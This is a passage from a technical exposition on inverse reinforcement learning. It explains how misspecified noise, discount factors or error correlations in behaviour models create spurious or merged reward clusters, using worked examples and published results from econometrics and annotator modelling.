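These conditions explain why some errors in the behaviour model distort the inferred reward and others create clusters. If all the demonstrators behave alike in the same situations, an error affects them all equally, so it shifts the best single type but often leaves no improvement in fit to be gained by splitting them. If the error differs between demonstrators, their totals spread out and a second type starts to improve the fit.

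Suppose all the walkers are impatient, with γ = 0.6, while the analyst still assumes γ₀ = 0.9. Suppose also that there is another junction, one step from the café and three from the park. The walkers choose the park 45 percent of the time at the nearer junction and 28 percent of the time at the farther one. If they all pass both junctions equally often, the best single type has a park weight of 0.86 and predicts 39 and 35 percent. The fit is poor, but no other park weight has a ratio above 1, however many choices each walker makes. The analyst correctly finds one type, but its park weight is well below the true 1.5.

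Suppose instead that half the walkers only ever pass the nearer junction and half only the farther one. The people and the model's error are the same as before. Choices at the nearer junction now imply a park weight of 1.0, and those at the farther junction imply 0.67. With 200 choices each, splitting the walkers into two clusters gains at least 1.1 nats per walker. The analyst would report two kinds of people, even though the walkers differ only in which junction they pass.

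An error that is the same for everyone in the same situation can still produce clusters if it makes one person's choices depend on each other. Suppose every walker at the original junction has the same reward and the same γ, but makes a new choice only every second day and repeats it the next day. Ten days then contain only five independent decisions, so the number of park visits has twice the variance the model predicts. Some walkers will go to the park eight or ten times by luck, and the model would fit the data better with one type that likes the park more and another that likes it less.

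Iwashige, Wakayama and colleagues (2025), in *On Misspecified Error Distributions in Bayesian Functional Clustering*, proved a theorem about this kind of modelling error in Dirichlet process mixtures that cluster whole curves, such as growth records, each measured at m points. Analysts usually assume that the errors at different points on a curve are independent, but neighbouring errors tend to be similar, so a curve can stay above or below its group's average for a long stretch.

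The theorem concerns the step in which the sampler reassigns one curve while the others stay where they are. Iwashige and colleagues compare the probability of opening a new cluster under the independent-error model with that under the true model. For a fixed number of curves, the ratio of the first to the second grows without limit as m increases. Two main conditions are that the curves are smooth and that differences between clusters are large relative to the noise. They also prove that the ratio tends to 1 if the assumed correlations are close enough to the true ones, even with an ordinary Dirichlet process prior. Earlier researchers had mostly tried to prevent surplus clusters by changing the prior over groupings, but Iwashige and colleagues argue that the error model is often the more immediate cause.

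The theorem covers continuous curves with normal errors, so it doesn't apply directly to choices, but the mechanism is similar. A long trajectory contains many observations of one person. If the model treats each appearance of a persistent quirk as independent evidence for a separate type, that evidence soon becomes overwhelming.

The same reasoning may help explain why Choi and Kim's simulated drivers, who probably made no mistakes, produced so few extra clusters. Like strict alternation, error-free driving varies less than the Boltzmann rule predicts, so the model is unlikely to add types.

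### One choice per person

If everyone chooses only once, and at the same junction, the data show only the overall share of park visits. They can't distinguish a population in which everyone goes to the park 56 percent of the time from one split evenly between rates of 67 and 45 percent, so the number of clusters depends mostly on the prior.

An analyst can learn more from single choices when people face different sets of options, but differences in reward can still imitate almost anything else. *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response* (McFadden and Train, 2000) showed this for random utility models, in which each person picks the option with the highest utility, but part of that utility is unobserved and so looks random to the analyst. This very broad class covers people with different levels of patience and people whose errors follow some rule other than Boltzmann's.

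McFadden and Train proved that, under mild conditions, a mixture of logit models can match the choice probabilities of any random utility model as closely as desired. A logit model is the Boltzmann rule applied to a weighted sum of features, and the mixture lets the weights vary across the population. If the weights take only a few distinct values, economists call the mixture a latent class model, and analysts fit this kind of model when they sort people into reward types.

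The proof has three steps:

1. Replace the true utility with a polynomial in the recorded attributes, whose coefficients vary from person to person. A polynomial of high enough degree comes as close as necessary.
2. Add a small random error from an extreme-value distribution to each option. For any one person, this turns the choice rule into a logit.
3. Shrink the added error until it hardly affects the choice probabilities. This is equivalent to raising β, or scaling up all the weights.

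With single choices and a rich enough set of features, a good fit with several reward types is not evidence that those types exist, because people who share a reward but differ in patience could produce the same choice probabilities. McFadden and Train say that a mixture can be interpreted either as real variation in taste or simply as a flexible approximation.

The theorem assumes the analyst can add features freely, but many applications use only a few. *A Separability Foundation for Random Coefficients Logit* (2023) points out that the theorem covers mixtures with unrestricted utilities, and that the version with linear utilities is narrower and so easier to identify. In *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models*, Chang, Narita and Saito (2022) worked out exactly when mixtures can match any random utility model when people choose from any subset of a fixed list of options. In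 general, the number of features must be at least the number of options minus one. This condition fails in data on four DVDs with two features each, where linear mixtures could not closely approximate half of the 24 possible preference rankings.

A small feature set therefore limits how much misfit the clusters can absorb, but it doesn't make them more trustworthy. The analyst may still find several types that together describe the population badly.

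Repeated choices restrict the model further because each type must account for a person's whole record. McFadden and Train note that their theorem still applies if one treats every possible sequence of choices as a separate option. But that would require features that describe entire sequences. A reward that adds up the features of individual steps has no feature for "alternates between café and park", so no mixture of reward types could reproduce the alternating walkers.

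### When the count keeps growing

A third and a fourth cluster can bring the same kind of gain as the second. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2021), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, studied finite mixtures with a prior on the number of components, which recover the correct number when their component distributions are right. They proved that if the true distribution is not a finite mixture of the assumed components, then under the conditions below, the posterior probability of any particular number of components tends to zero as the data accumulate, so the inferred number keeps growing. This holds even when the error in the components is arbitrarily small.

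The theorem has two assumptions:

- **The mixtures can come close.** The prior gives positive probability to mixtures within any chosen KL divergence of the true distribution, however small.
- **The components behave regularly.** Similar parameters give similar distributions, and no two different finite mixtures describe the same distribution. In addition, when parameters run off towards extreme values, the component must become either extremely flat or extremely concentrated.

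Normal distributions with unknown means and variances satisfy the second assumption.

The proof begins with a standard result that the posterior concentrates around the true distribution when the first assumption holds. Cai and colleagues then show that mixtures with at most k components can't come arbitrarily close to that distribution. Suppose some sequence of such mixtures did. If their parameters stayed within a bounded region, the true distribution would itself be a mixture of at most k components, which contradicts the starting assumption. If the parameters didn't stay bounded, some components would become too flat or too concentrated for the mixtures to converge to the true distribution. So for any fixed k, these mixtures stay at least some minimum distance from the true distribution, and enough data will eventually rule them out.

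Setting a maximum number of components doesn't solve the problem. Cai and colleagues show that the posterior then typically concentrates on that maximum, so the inferred number of components is simply the limit the analyst chose.

In simulations with 50 to 10,000 observations, the estimated number of normal components kept rising with the sample size when the data came from one or two Laplace distributions, which have a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal distribution. The estimate also rose when only 1 percent of the observations came from a Laplace distribution and the rest came from two normal groups. When all the data were normal, it settled on the correct number.

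They then analysed gene-expression data from 3,008 mouse brain cells and from 203 samples of human lung tissue, using normal components with no correlations between genes. They drew nested subsets of increasing size from each data set. The smallest subsets (100 cells for the mouse data) gave the known number of groups, and larger ones gave more. At each sample size the posterior could look quite certain, so a researcher with only one data set would have had no warning that the count depended on sample size.

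The real data are less conclusive than the simulations. A larger sample of cells can reveal rare subtypes that the reference labels ignore, so some of the additional components may be real. Repeating the fit on subsets of the data is still a useful check for anyone who reports a number of types. If the number rises steadily as demonstrators are added, it depends on the sample size and doesn't yet describe the population.

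The theorem covers finite mixtures. For Dirichlet process mixtures, Cai and colleagues only conjecture the same result.

### Why choice data are different

The theorem often doesn't apply to choice data. When demonstrators make a fixed number of choices from a finite set of actions, only finitely many records are possible. If some mixture of reward types reproduces the true distribution exactly, a finite number of types can do so, and the theorem's premise fails. If no mixture reproduces it, as with the alternating walkers, the model's KL divergence from the true distribution can't fall below some positive minimum, and the first assumption fails.

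In the second case, the posterior should settle at the mixture closest to the true distribution. Kleijn and van der Vaart prove this for Dirichlet process mixtures with a bounded parameter, if the true distribution isn't too large relative to the closest mixture and the prior gives positive probability to that mixture's neighbourhood. Their theorem covers continuous data and one parameter, but the argument should carry over to a finite set of records and bounded reward weights.

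The closest mixture needs only a limited number of types. Lindsay showed that a maximum-likelihood mixture exists with no more types than there are distinct observations. Ten choices at one junction can give only eleven different totals, from zero park visits to ten, so eleven types are always enough. The gradient condition gives a sharper bound, by an argument like the one Polyanskiy and Wu describe for Poisson counts. Here the average likelihood ratio is a polynomial of degree ten in the probability of choosing the park. Such a polynomial can't reach a maximum of 1 at more than six points from 0 to 1 unless it is constant, and in the constant case six types are also enough. Misfit can therefore never require more than six types at this junction, even with a million walkers. The Dirichlet process prior can still add small clusters of its own.

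For realistic trajectories, the bound is too high to be of much use. In Choi and Kim's gridworld, an agent that chooses among four actions at each of 40 steps has 4⁴⁰ possible action sequences, or about 10²⁴. No data set will come close to that size, so the number of clusters could keep rising over every sample size an analyst will see.

The number of clusters may grow slowly, however. Polyanskiy and Wu studied mixtures of normal distributions with equal variances, fitted by maximum likelihood with no penalty for extra components. When the true types vary continuously without heavy tails, the number of fitted components grows no faster than log n, where n is the sample size. When the types are normally distributed, it must grow about that fast. If people's patience or care varies continuously and a similar pattern holds, each tenfold increase in the sample would add roughly the same number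 of types.

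## Wrong and unequal temperatures

Errors in the inverse temperature β are the easiest to trace. As in physics, a higher temperature means more disorder, so a careless person has a high temperature and a low β. If everyone has the same β and the analyst assumes the wrong value, the inferred number of types usually stays correct. It becomes less reliable when people differ in β, or when the analyst has also fixed the overall size of the reward weights.

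### One wrong value for everyone

Suppose the walkers at the original junction have weights of 1 for the café and 1.5 for the park and a β of 2, but the analyst assumes β₀ = 5. The Boltzmann rule multiplies β by Q, so the analyst needs Q values 0.4 times the true ones to reproduce the walkers' choices. Multiplying both reward weights by 0.4 produces these values, because Q is computed from the rewards by adding, discounting, averaging and taking a maximum, all of which preserve a positive scale factor. The inferred weights are then 0.4 and 0.6. They reproduce the walkers' choices at every junction, so adding a second type would not improve the fit.

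Skalse and Abate (2023) proved a general result of this kind in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They considered an algorithm that assumes one behaviour model but receives unlimited data from a demonstrator who follows another. They call the assumed model robust if the inferred reward is guaranteed to rank all policies (rules that give the probability of each action in each state) in the same order as the true reward. The Boltzmann model with any β₀ is robust when the demonstrator follows the Boltzmann rule with a different β, but it is not robust to any other error.

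The proof starts from a list of the changes to a reward that never alter its ranking of policies:

- multiplying the reward by a positive constant;
- shifting reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average;
- adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state. These additions cancel along a path, apart from a term that depends on where the path begins.

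Only the multiplication affects Boltzmann choices, and it affects them exactly as a change in β would. A wrong β is therefore the only error that always leads to a reward that ranks policies correctly. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between the inferred and the true reward, which is zero when the two rank policies alike. The distance is zero for a wrong β, however large the error.

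This works only if the scale of the reward is free. Several earlier examples removed that freedom by keeping the café's weight at 1, a common simplification. With β₀ = 5 and the café's weight at 1, the walkers' choices at the original junction imply a park weight of 1.27. At the junction three steps from the park, the same walkers' choices imply 1.34. Walkers who pass only the first junction would then appear to have slightly different tastes from walkers who pass only the second, although everyone's β is the same.

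Raising β₀ from 2 to 5 without adjusting the prior on rewards is equivalent to keeping β₀ at 2 and making the prior 2.5 times as wide. A wider prior increases the penalty for each new cluster, here by up to 0.9 nats per reward weight, or 5.5 nats with six weights. This can change the number of clusters found in a small sample, but the effect fades in a large one because the penalty doesn't grow with the number of demonstrators. An analyst who tries several values of β₀ should scale the prior's width in inverse proportion to β₀, or the comparison will mix the effects of the two settings.

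### Different values for different people

Suppose people differ in β. Everyone chooses repeatedly between two options, and everyone's reward gives the better option an advantage of 1. Half the people have β = 1 and pick the better option 73 percent of the time. The other half have β = 4 and pick it 98 percent of the time. If the analyst assumes β₀ = 1 for everyone, the only way to explain the second half's choices is to infer an advantage of 4, so they seem to prefer the better option four times as strongly as the first half.

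With 20 choices from each person, adding this second type improves the fit by 0.89 nats per person. By the rough comparison derived earlier, that gain outweighs the penalty for an extra type with even a handful of people. With only five choices each, the gain is 0.07 nats per person, and outweighing the penalty takes about 60 people. The second type is spurious, since the two halves differ only in β.

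Spurious types of this sort can be recognised because their weights differ in scale but keep the same ratio. If the true weights on two features are 1 and 0.5, the careless half receive weights of 1 and 0.5 and the careful half weights of 4 and 2. In a plot of one weight against the other, both groups lie on the same straight line from the origin, and they rank every pair of options the same way. If β varies smoothly across the population, the clusters will be spread along that line. If the population also contains two real types, each can split, so that two sets of wants and two levels of care produce four clusters.

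This is consistent with the robustness theorem. Skalse and Abate even allow β to depend on the reward, so park lovers may be more careless than café lovers. The theorem guarantees only that each inferred reward will rank policies correctly. All the rewards along the line do so, but a mixture model treats rewards of different lengths as different types.

An analyst can check for this problem by scaling each cluster's weight vector to unit length and comparing the results. Clusters that then coincide may differ only in β. The check needs at least two features, because with a single weight, any two groups that prefer the same option coincide after scaling.

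Finding two clusters with proportional weights doesn't prove that the types are spurious. The Boltzmann rule predicts the same choices for people who care intensely about everything and people who make few mistakes. The analyst can therefore report that the two clusters rank the options alike, but would need other evidence to tell whether their members differ in how strongly they care or in how often they make mistakes.

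### When the size of the reward is fixed

Analysts often set the length of the weight vector to 1 to settle the trade-off between β and the size of the weights. This does no harm if β remains free. If they also fix β, the model can no longer adjust to the amount of noise in the data, and that noise may appear in the results as disagreement about values.

In a hypothetical population, everyone likes two features equally, with weights of 0.71 and 0.71 (a vector of length 1), and has a β of 1. Each person makes two choices. In one, the options differ by one unit of the first feature, and in the other by one unit of the second. Each person has a 67 percent chance of picking the better option in each choice. The analyst fixes the length at 1 and sets β₀ = 5, which would give a person with these weights a 97 percent chance.

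No single type fits, and the best one loses 1.0 nat per person. Its weights are 0.98 and 0.21, in either order, rather than equal, because putting nearly all the length on one feature lets the model predict more errors on the other. Fixing the length can therefore distort the population's apparent priorities before any clusters form.

A mixture of four types reproduces the data exactly:

| Weights on the two features | Share of the population |
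|---|---|
| 0.71, 0.71 | 46 percent |
| 0.71, −0.71 | 22 percent |
| −0.71, 0.71 | 22 percent |
| −0.71, −0.71 | 10 percent |

The model allows for an error rate of only 3 percent, while the actual rate is 33 percent. It attributes the excess errors to people who dislike a feature and chose accordingly. As a result, it infers that more than half the population dislikes the feature, although everyone likes it.

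Two types are enough for an exact fit, so four aren't necessary. In the two-type version, 67 percent of people have weights of 0.14 and 0.99, and 33 percent have weights of 0.14 and −0.99. People therefore appear to care little about the first feature and disagree strongly about the second. A Bayesian comparison would tend to favour this version because it penalises every additional parameter. Exchanging the two features gives another exact fit, so the feature people appear to disagree about is arbitrary.

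Skalse and Abate's robustness theorem doesn't apply to this example because it requires that the assumed model be able to produce the demonstrator's behaviour with some reward. With β₀ = 5 and a length of 1, no reward leads to a 67 percent success rate on both features.

More choices from each person change the picture without correcting it. After 20 choices per feature, a typical person has chosen well about 13 times on each, which looks nothing like dislike, and the types with opposed values nearly vanish. But the model still can't represent someone who is moderately reliable on both features. A half-and-half mixture of the two lopsided types, with weights of 0.98 and 0.21 and the reverse, now fits better than either alone by about 4 nats per person. It sorts people by luck, according to the feature on which they happened to make fewer mistakes. The analyst would see two groups with different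 priorities. (This persists because the two features matter exactly equally. If one mattered somewhat more, long enough records would pull almost everyone into the same type.)

Setting β₀ too low has the opposite effect and can merge real types. Suppose half the people have weights of 0.71 and 0.71 and the other half 0.71 and −0.71, so they disagree about the second feature. Everyone has a β of 1 and makes ten choices per feature. With the length of the weight vectors fixed at 1 and the correct β₀ of 1, adding a second type improves the fit by 0.29 nats per person. With β₀ = 0.2, no second type improves the fit, however large the population, and the analyst finds a single type that cares only about the first feature.

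This happens because at such a low β₀ the model can't fully account even for the preference everyone shares. It predicts at most 55 percent success on the first feature, while the actual rate is 67 percent, so the best fit puts all the available length there. Moving some of it to the second feature would worsen the fit on the first more than it improved the fit on the second. A second type begins to help only at about 22 choices per feature.

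A prior can limit the length of the weight vector less strictly than fixing it would. A uniform prior that keeps every weight between −1 and 1 allows shorter vectors, so it doesn't cause problems when β₀ is too high. When β₀ is too low, it can merge real types if fitting the data requires weights beyond the limit. A tight normal prior around zero has a similar effect, though enough data can overcome it.

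### Scale and taste in choice surveys

Economists have argued for more than two decades about whether people who seem to have different tastes merely differ in how noisy their choices are. They call differences in noise scale heterogeneity. *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* (Hess and Train, 2017) defines it as variation in how much people respond to factors outside the model compared with factors inside it. On this definition, a person with a low β may be choosing carefully on grounds that the analyst didn't record.

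The debate matters for reward clusters because marketing researchers have long sorted consumers into latent classes, the economists' counterpart to reward types. An earlier version of *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (Fiebig, Keane and colleagues, 2010) notes that these classes are appealing partly because researchers can name them, for example as "couch potatoes" or "trend setters". Researchers could easily give a similar name to a class of people who answered the survey carefully.

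Fiebig and colleagues compared several models on ten data sets from surveys in which people chose between hypothetical medical procedures, mobile phones, pizza deliveries, holidays or charge cards. The standard model let each person's weights vary according to a normal distribution. A scale-only model kept the ratios between the weights the same for everyone and let only their common scale vary. A combined model allowed both kinds of variation. On two criteria that penalise extra parameters, the combined model did best on seven data sets, the scale-only model on three and the standard model on none.

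Fiebig and colleagues measured how much of the total improvement in fit came from varying the scale alone. The share was far larger in the four data sets about medical decisions and mobile phones than in the six about pizza, holidays and charge cards. They suggest tentatively that people differ more in scale when the options are complicated. If they are right, spurious types that differ only in length should be more common in studies of decisions with complicated options.

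Two years later, Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, argued that results like these can't show that people differ in noise, though they accept that such differences probably exist. They reason that choices depend only on the product of scale and taste, so a model whose weights vary and may be correlated already includes any variation in scale. Adding a separate scale factor gives the distribution of the weights a more flexible shape, and the fit may improve for that reason alone. In the models Fiebig and colleagues compared, for instance, adding scale turned a normal distribution into a product of a normal and a lognormal one.

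Hess and Rose illustrated this with a Danish survey in which 2,197 people made 17,020 choices between two routes that differed in travel time and cost. In the last three models below, the weights follow lognormal distributions, as does the scale where it varies. The product of two lognormal variables is also lognormal, so adding scale can't change the shape of the distribution.

| What varies between people | Parameters | Log-likelihood |
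|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | −11,379 |
| Scale only | 3 | −10,257 |
| Time and cost weights, independently | 4 | −9,463 |
| Time and cost weights independently, plus scale | 5 | −9,326 |
| Time and cost weights, with correlation, no scale | 5 | −9,327 |

The fourth and fifth models fit equally well, apart from simulation error, because they are the same model written in two ways. An analyst who fitted only the fourth would conclude that people differ in scale, while one who fitted only the fifth would conclude that people who mind delays also tend to mind expense.

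Letting only the scale vary between people improves the log-likelihood by 1,121 with one extra parameter. This is not strong evidence that some people are noisier than others, because the model has no other way to represent differences between people and the scale factor picks up whatever differences there are. Varying the scale also lowers the estimated value of an hour's travel time from 38 kroner to 9.

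The table shows that differences in Boltzmann noise can't explain all the variation in the Danish data. If people differed only in scale, their time and cost weights would be exactly proportional, and freeing the correlation wouldn't improve the fit, but it improves the log-likelihood by another 931. An analyst can apply the same test to reward clusters. If the weights aren't proportional, unequal values of β can't be the whole explanation.

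Hess and Train extend the criticism to latent classes. They point out that an ordinary latent class model already allows for differences in scale, because each class has its own weights and one class's weights can all be larger than another's. The problem of the careful and careless halves therefore also arises in a finite mixture. They also examine a variant that adds several levels of scale to each class. Its scale factor captures any variation within a class that raises or lowers the weights together, so it doesn't separate noise from taste either. An appendix collects mistaken claims to the contrary from published papers, submissions and referees' reports.

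Hess and Rose suggest ways to separate scale from taste. An analyst can tie the scale to something measurable about the person or the choice, or use additional information, such as how engaged the person was with the survey. A utility that isn't linear in the weights would also help, though they say researchers rarely use one. Hess and Train warn about linking scale to demographic variables while some variation in scale remains unexplained. If older and younger people differ in taste but the model allows age to affect only the scale, the difference will appear as a difference in noise.

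### Misjudging people's reliability

The econometric studies vary the distribution of β between people. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2023) instead tested what happens when an analyst assumes the wrong β for a single person. The study simulated people in a gridworld where the reward depended on the colours of the squares. The simulated people gave demonstrations, compared pairs of trajectories or stopped a robot partway along its route. The study then inferred the reward using β₀ = 1, the true β, or a value fitted in a calibration phase, in which each simulated person gave five responses for each of four known rewards.

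The fitted β did about as well as the true one. The default of 1 did significantly worse when people's choices were much noisier than it implied. Setting β too low did far less damage than setting it too high.

This does not contradict the robustness theorem, which assumes unlimited data and a reward that can take any scale. Ghosal and colleagues inferred the reward from five responses and chose among 1,000 candidate rewards, which limits how far the scale can adjust.

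The damage is uneven because it depends on whether a person makes mistakes. If they never do, the true reward remains a best-fitting one whatever β₀ is. After a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as β₀ rises. When the better option has an advantage of 1, a single mistake lowers the log-likelihood of the true reward by 1.3 nats at β₀ = 1 and 5.0 nats at β₀ = 5. In a Dirichlet process mixture with κ = 1, the seating rule gives log-odds of 4.6 nats for joining a cluster of 99 people over opening a new one. With a fixed reward length and β₀ = 5, a couple of mistakes in a short record can therefore put someone in a new cluster.

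Ghosal and colleagues advise analysts who can't estimate β to err on the low side. That is sensible for learning one person's reward, where the main danger is overconfidence, but less helpful for counting types. In the example with β₀ = 0.2, the low value hid a real disagreement that divided the population in half. An analyst counting types should report results for values of β₀ above and below the best guess.

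The researchers also simulated people with systematic biases. Fitting β improved the results for people who were short-sighted or who judged an experience by its most intense moment, but not for people who overestimated or underestimated the chance of good outcomes. Even where it helped, the results were often much worse than with a correct model of the bias. A well-chosen β can compensate for some errors elsewhere in the behaviour model, but not reliably.

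Finally, they ran a small study with seven real people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. They made the controls for the demonstrations slippery so that demonstrating would be harder than comparing. Fitting β improved the inference from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, where people were nearly always right. The study is too small to show how much β varies in general, but it illustrates that β depends on the task and the interface as much as on the person. If half the people in a data set had used slippery controls and half had not, a mixture with a single β₀ could group them by their controls, making them look like two types of people.

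### Annotators who differ in noise

Since 2025, much of the work on unequal β has been about annotators, the people who compare language models' answers so that developers can train the models on their preferences. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) classes disagreement as noise when it comes from inattention or unclear instructions, and as signal when it comes from people's own beliefs and experiences. The two kinds are hard to separate because they look the same in the data.

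Many researchers deal with this by assuming that everyone shares one reward and attributing the remaining differences to noise. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) brought the economists' model of varying scale into this field. It estimates one reward for all annotators and lets β depend on information about the annotator or the context. The formula for β must include a known part that isn't zero everywhere, because otherwise we couldn't tell from the data whether β or the reward was larger.

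*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) estimates a separate β for each worker together with a reward for every item. It fixes the size of the rewards but rescales the β values to compensate, which avoids the problem that arises when both are fixed. β can also be negative. A value of 1 describes an ideal worker, 0 someone who answers at random, and −1 an "adversarial" worker who tends to prefer the worse item.

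A worker with a β of −1 makes exactly the same choices as one with a β of 1 and the opposite reward. A mixture model would report a type with opposed values where Shejole and colleagues report an adversary, and comparisons alone can't show which description is right. If the topic is politically divisive, the supposed adversaries may be sincere people in the minority. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) notes that in models of this type, reversing the reward and every annotator's sign together doesn't change the predicted choices. The analyst has to use information from outside the data to decide which side is trustworthy.

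Shejole and colleagues also describe an older model, Crowd-BT, in which a worker gives the Boltzmann answer with some probability and the reverse answer otherwise. They point out that this is mathematically a mixture of a reward and its opposite. This equivalence explains why the four-type fit worked so well in the earlier example, where treating each choice as a Crowd-BT answer with 68 percent reliability gives the table of opposed values.

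A mixture with a single β₀ can represent careless people as a group with its own values. The opposite error is also possible, since a model with a single reward can treat people as careless when their values differ. The Bayesian model in *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) is meant to avoid both errors by using annotators' backgrounds to remove noisy answers but keep disagreements that follow group lines. On synthetic data with such disagreements, it recovered the true answers better than traditional methods of combining annotations. This approach depends on background being related to values. If one group was less attentive, perhaps because the task was in its second language, some of that inattention could look like systematic disagreement.

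The form of the noise also matters. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) sets out two models of an annotator who isn't fully committed. In one, β is lower, so the annotator makes mistakes mostly when the options are close. In the other, the annotator answers some questions properly and the rest at random, however easy they are.

Random answers of this kind can make the check for proportional weights fail. For example, two people might both have weights of 4 and 1 on two features and a β of 1, but one of them guesses on a fifth of the questions. Each question again changes one feature by one unit. The attentive person picks the better option 98 percent of the time for the first feature and 73 percent for the second. The guesser does so 89 and 68 percent of the time. An analyst who assumes β₀ = 1 would infer weights of 2.05 and 0.78 for the guesser. The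 ratio between the weights falls from 4 to 2.6, so the guesser seems to have different priorities and not merely weaker preferences. Estimating a separate β for each person wouldn't remove this spurious type, because changing β can't change the ratio.

A person's β may also vary from one kind of question to another. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes annotator-specific values of β as a common way to model differences between annotators, but notes that they reduce each person to one number in every context. With a single β, someone who judges factual accuracy carefully and writing style carelessly would seem to care less about style than they do. So although proportional weights are a good reason to suspect unequal β, weights that aren't proportional don't rule out differences in how carefully people judge.

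## A wrong discount factor

Rescaling the reward weights can make up for a wrong β shared by everyone, but not for a wrong γ. Rescaling multiplies the value of every outcome by the same factor, but replacing γ with γ₀ multiplies the value of an outcome d steps away by (γ₀/γ)ᵈ. If people discount at 0.7 and the model uses 0.95, its values are correct for immediate outcomes, 36 percent too high for outcomes one step away, and 4.6 times the correct value for outcomes five steps away.

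The error acts as a common factor only if all of each person's outcomes lie equally far ahead. Even then, people whose outcomes are more distant would seem to have a lower β.

### One reward, two apparent types

In a hypothetical population, everyone repeatedly chooses between a small item now and a large item later. Half the people have to wait one step for the large item, and the other half five. They all value the small item at 1 and the large one at 2, and have γ = 0.7 and β = 2. The analyst has the right β but assumes γ₀ = 0.95, and fixes the small item's value at 1.

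With a one-step delay, the large item is worth 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 at the moment of choice. The model uses a discount factor of 0.95, so the analyst infers a value of 1.4 / 0.95 = 1.47. With a five-step delay, the large item is worth 2 × 0.7⁵ = 0.34, and the analyst infers 0.34 / 0.95⁵ = 0.43. Half of the population seems to like the large item about 50 percent more than the small one, and the other half less than half as much as the small one.

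The best single type values the large item at 1.09. It predicts that people choose the large item 52 percent of the time after a short delay and 42 percent after a long one, but the true figures are 69 and 21 percent. With 20 choices from each person, a second type improves the fit by at least 0.9 nats per person, so data from a few people are enough to produce it. The second type is spurious because it would disappear if the analyst set γ₀ to 0.7.

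As with the walkers who passed different junctions, the two halves differ only in the delays they face. Real populations often face different delays too. If patients in one region wait longer for a procedure than patients in another, a mixture with the wrong γ₀ could assign different preferences to the two regions.

### When the reward absorbs the error

The analyst made matters worse by fixing the small item's value. Suppose instead that both values are free and that everyone chooses at both delays. The large item's Q value minus the small item's is 0.40 at one step and −0.66 at five. The analyst therefore needs a small value s and a large value l such that

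0.95 × l − s = 0.40

0.95⁵ × l − s = −0.66

The solution is about 5.3 for the small item and 6.0 for the large one. These values reproduce everyone's choices exactly, so a second type can't improve the fit and the analyst correctly finds one type.

However, the inferred reward wrongly implies that people like the small item almost as much as the large one. The error would become obvious if they were offered a choice between the small item and nothing. They would take the item 88 percent of the time, but the model predicts that they would almost always take it.

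The exact fit also depends on having only two delays. The next table adds a third delay of ten steps and shows how often people choose the large item.

| Delay | Actual | Predicted with values 5.3 and 6.0 | Predicted by the best single type (3.7 and 4.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 69 percent | 69 percent | 65 percent |
| 5 steps | 21 percent | 21 percent | 30 percent |
| 10 steps | 13 percent | 3 percent | 9 percent |

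No pair of values can match all three delays. The gap between the true and assumed Q differences is a sum of two exponential curves and a constant, which can equal zero at no more than two delays.

If everyone faces all three delays equally often, this misfit has little effect on the number of types. In long records, a second type improves the fit by only about 0.01 nats per person, so justifying one would take roughly a thousand people.

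The result is very different if people face different pairs of delays. Suppose half of them choose at one and five steps, and the other half at five and ten. Values of 5.3 and 6.0 again fit the first half's choices exactly. The values that fit the second half's choices are 1.9 and 1.6, so these people seem to prefer the small item. With 100 choices at each delay, separating the two halves gains at least 1.6 nats per person.

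People who differ in patience also end up in separate clusters, even if they all face the same two delays. People whose γ is 0.95 would get the correct weights of 1 and 2, while people whose γ is 0.7 would get 5.3 and 6.0. Comparing the weights after scaling them to the same length can expose differences in β, but it wouldn't expose this difference in γ because the two pairs aren't proportional.

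*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies a closely related problem, in which several experts share a reward but have different, unknown discount factors. In the paper's example, a doctor who takes patients off ventilators more aggressively than a colleague may have the same goal but put more weight on immediate changes in the patient's condition.

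Yao and colleagues looked for a single reward that explains all the experts. For a behaviour model closely related to the Boltzmann rule, they proved that if the discount factors are wrong, either no shared reward reproduces the experts' behaviour or exactly one does (up to a constant), and that one may not be the true reward. In their experiments with more than two experts, a shared reward existed only for a small set of discount factors.

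Requiring all demonstrators to share a reward therefore helps to reveal a wrong γ, because the analyst usually finds that no single reward fits. A mixture model drops that requirement and can fit separate rewards to the aggressive doctor and the cautious doctor, so the analyst may never notice that γ₀ is wrong.

### How much damage a small error can do

Skalse and Abate asked how far the inferred reward can be from the true one when γ₀ is slightly wrong. To measure this, they used a distance from a family called STARC metrics, which they compute as follows:

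1. Take each reward together with all the variants that produce the same Boltzmann choices. Keep the smallest variant, meaning the one with the lowest sum of squares.
2. Scale that variant to length 1.
3. Take half the straight-line distance between the two results.

The distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of rewards, including unrelated ones, are about 0.5 apart. The distance is proportional, within fixed bounds, to the most that someone could lose by optimising one reward when the other is correct.

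Their theorem covers any behaviour model whose predictions don't change when γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is added to the reward (potential shaping). This includes the Boltzmann rule and perfectly optimal behaviour. If γ₀ differs from γ even slightly, there is no guaranteed bound below 0.5 on the distance between the reward inferred with such a model and the true one. This holds in every environment where actions sometimes affect which state comes next.

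A numerical version of one of their examples shows why. A traveller can go straight to a destination or stop at a village on the way. Suppose we add 900 to the reward for entering the village and subtract 1,000 from the reward for leaving it. For a traveller with γ = 0.90, the changes cancel (900 − 0.90 × 1,000 = 0), so the traveller behaves as before. With γ = 0.91, they lower the value of the village route by 10, which outweighs ordinary rewards of 1 or 2.

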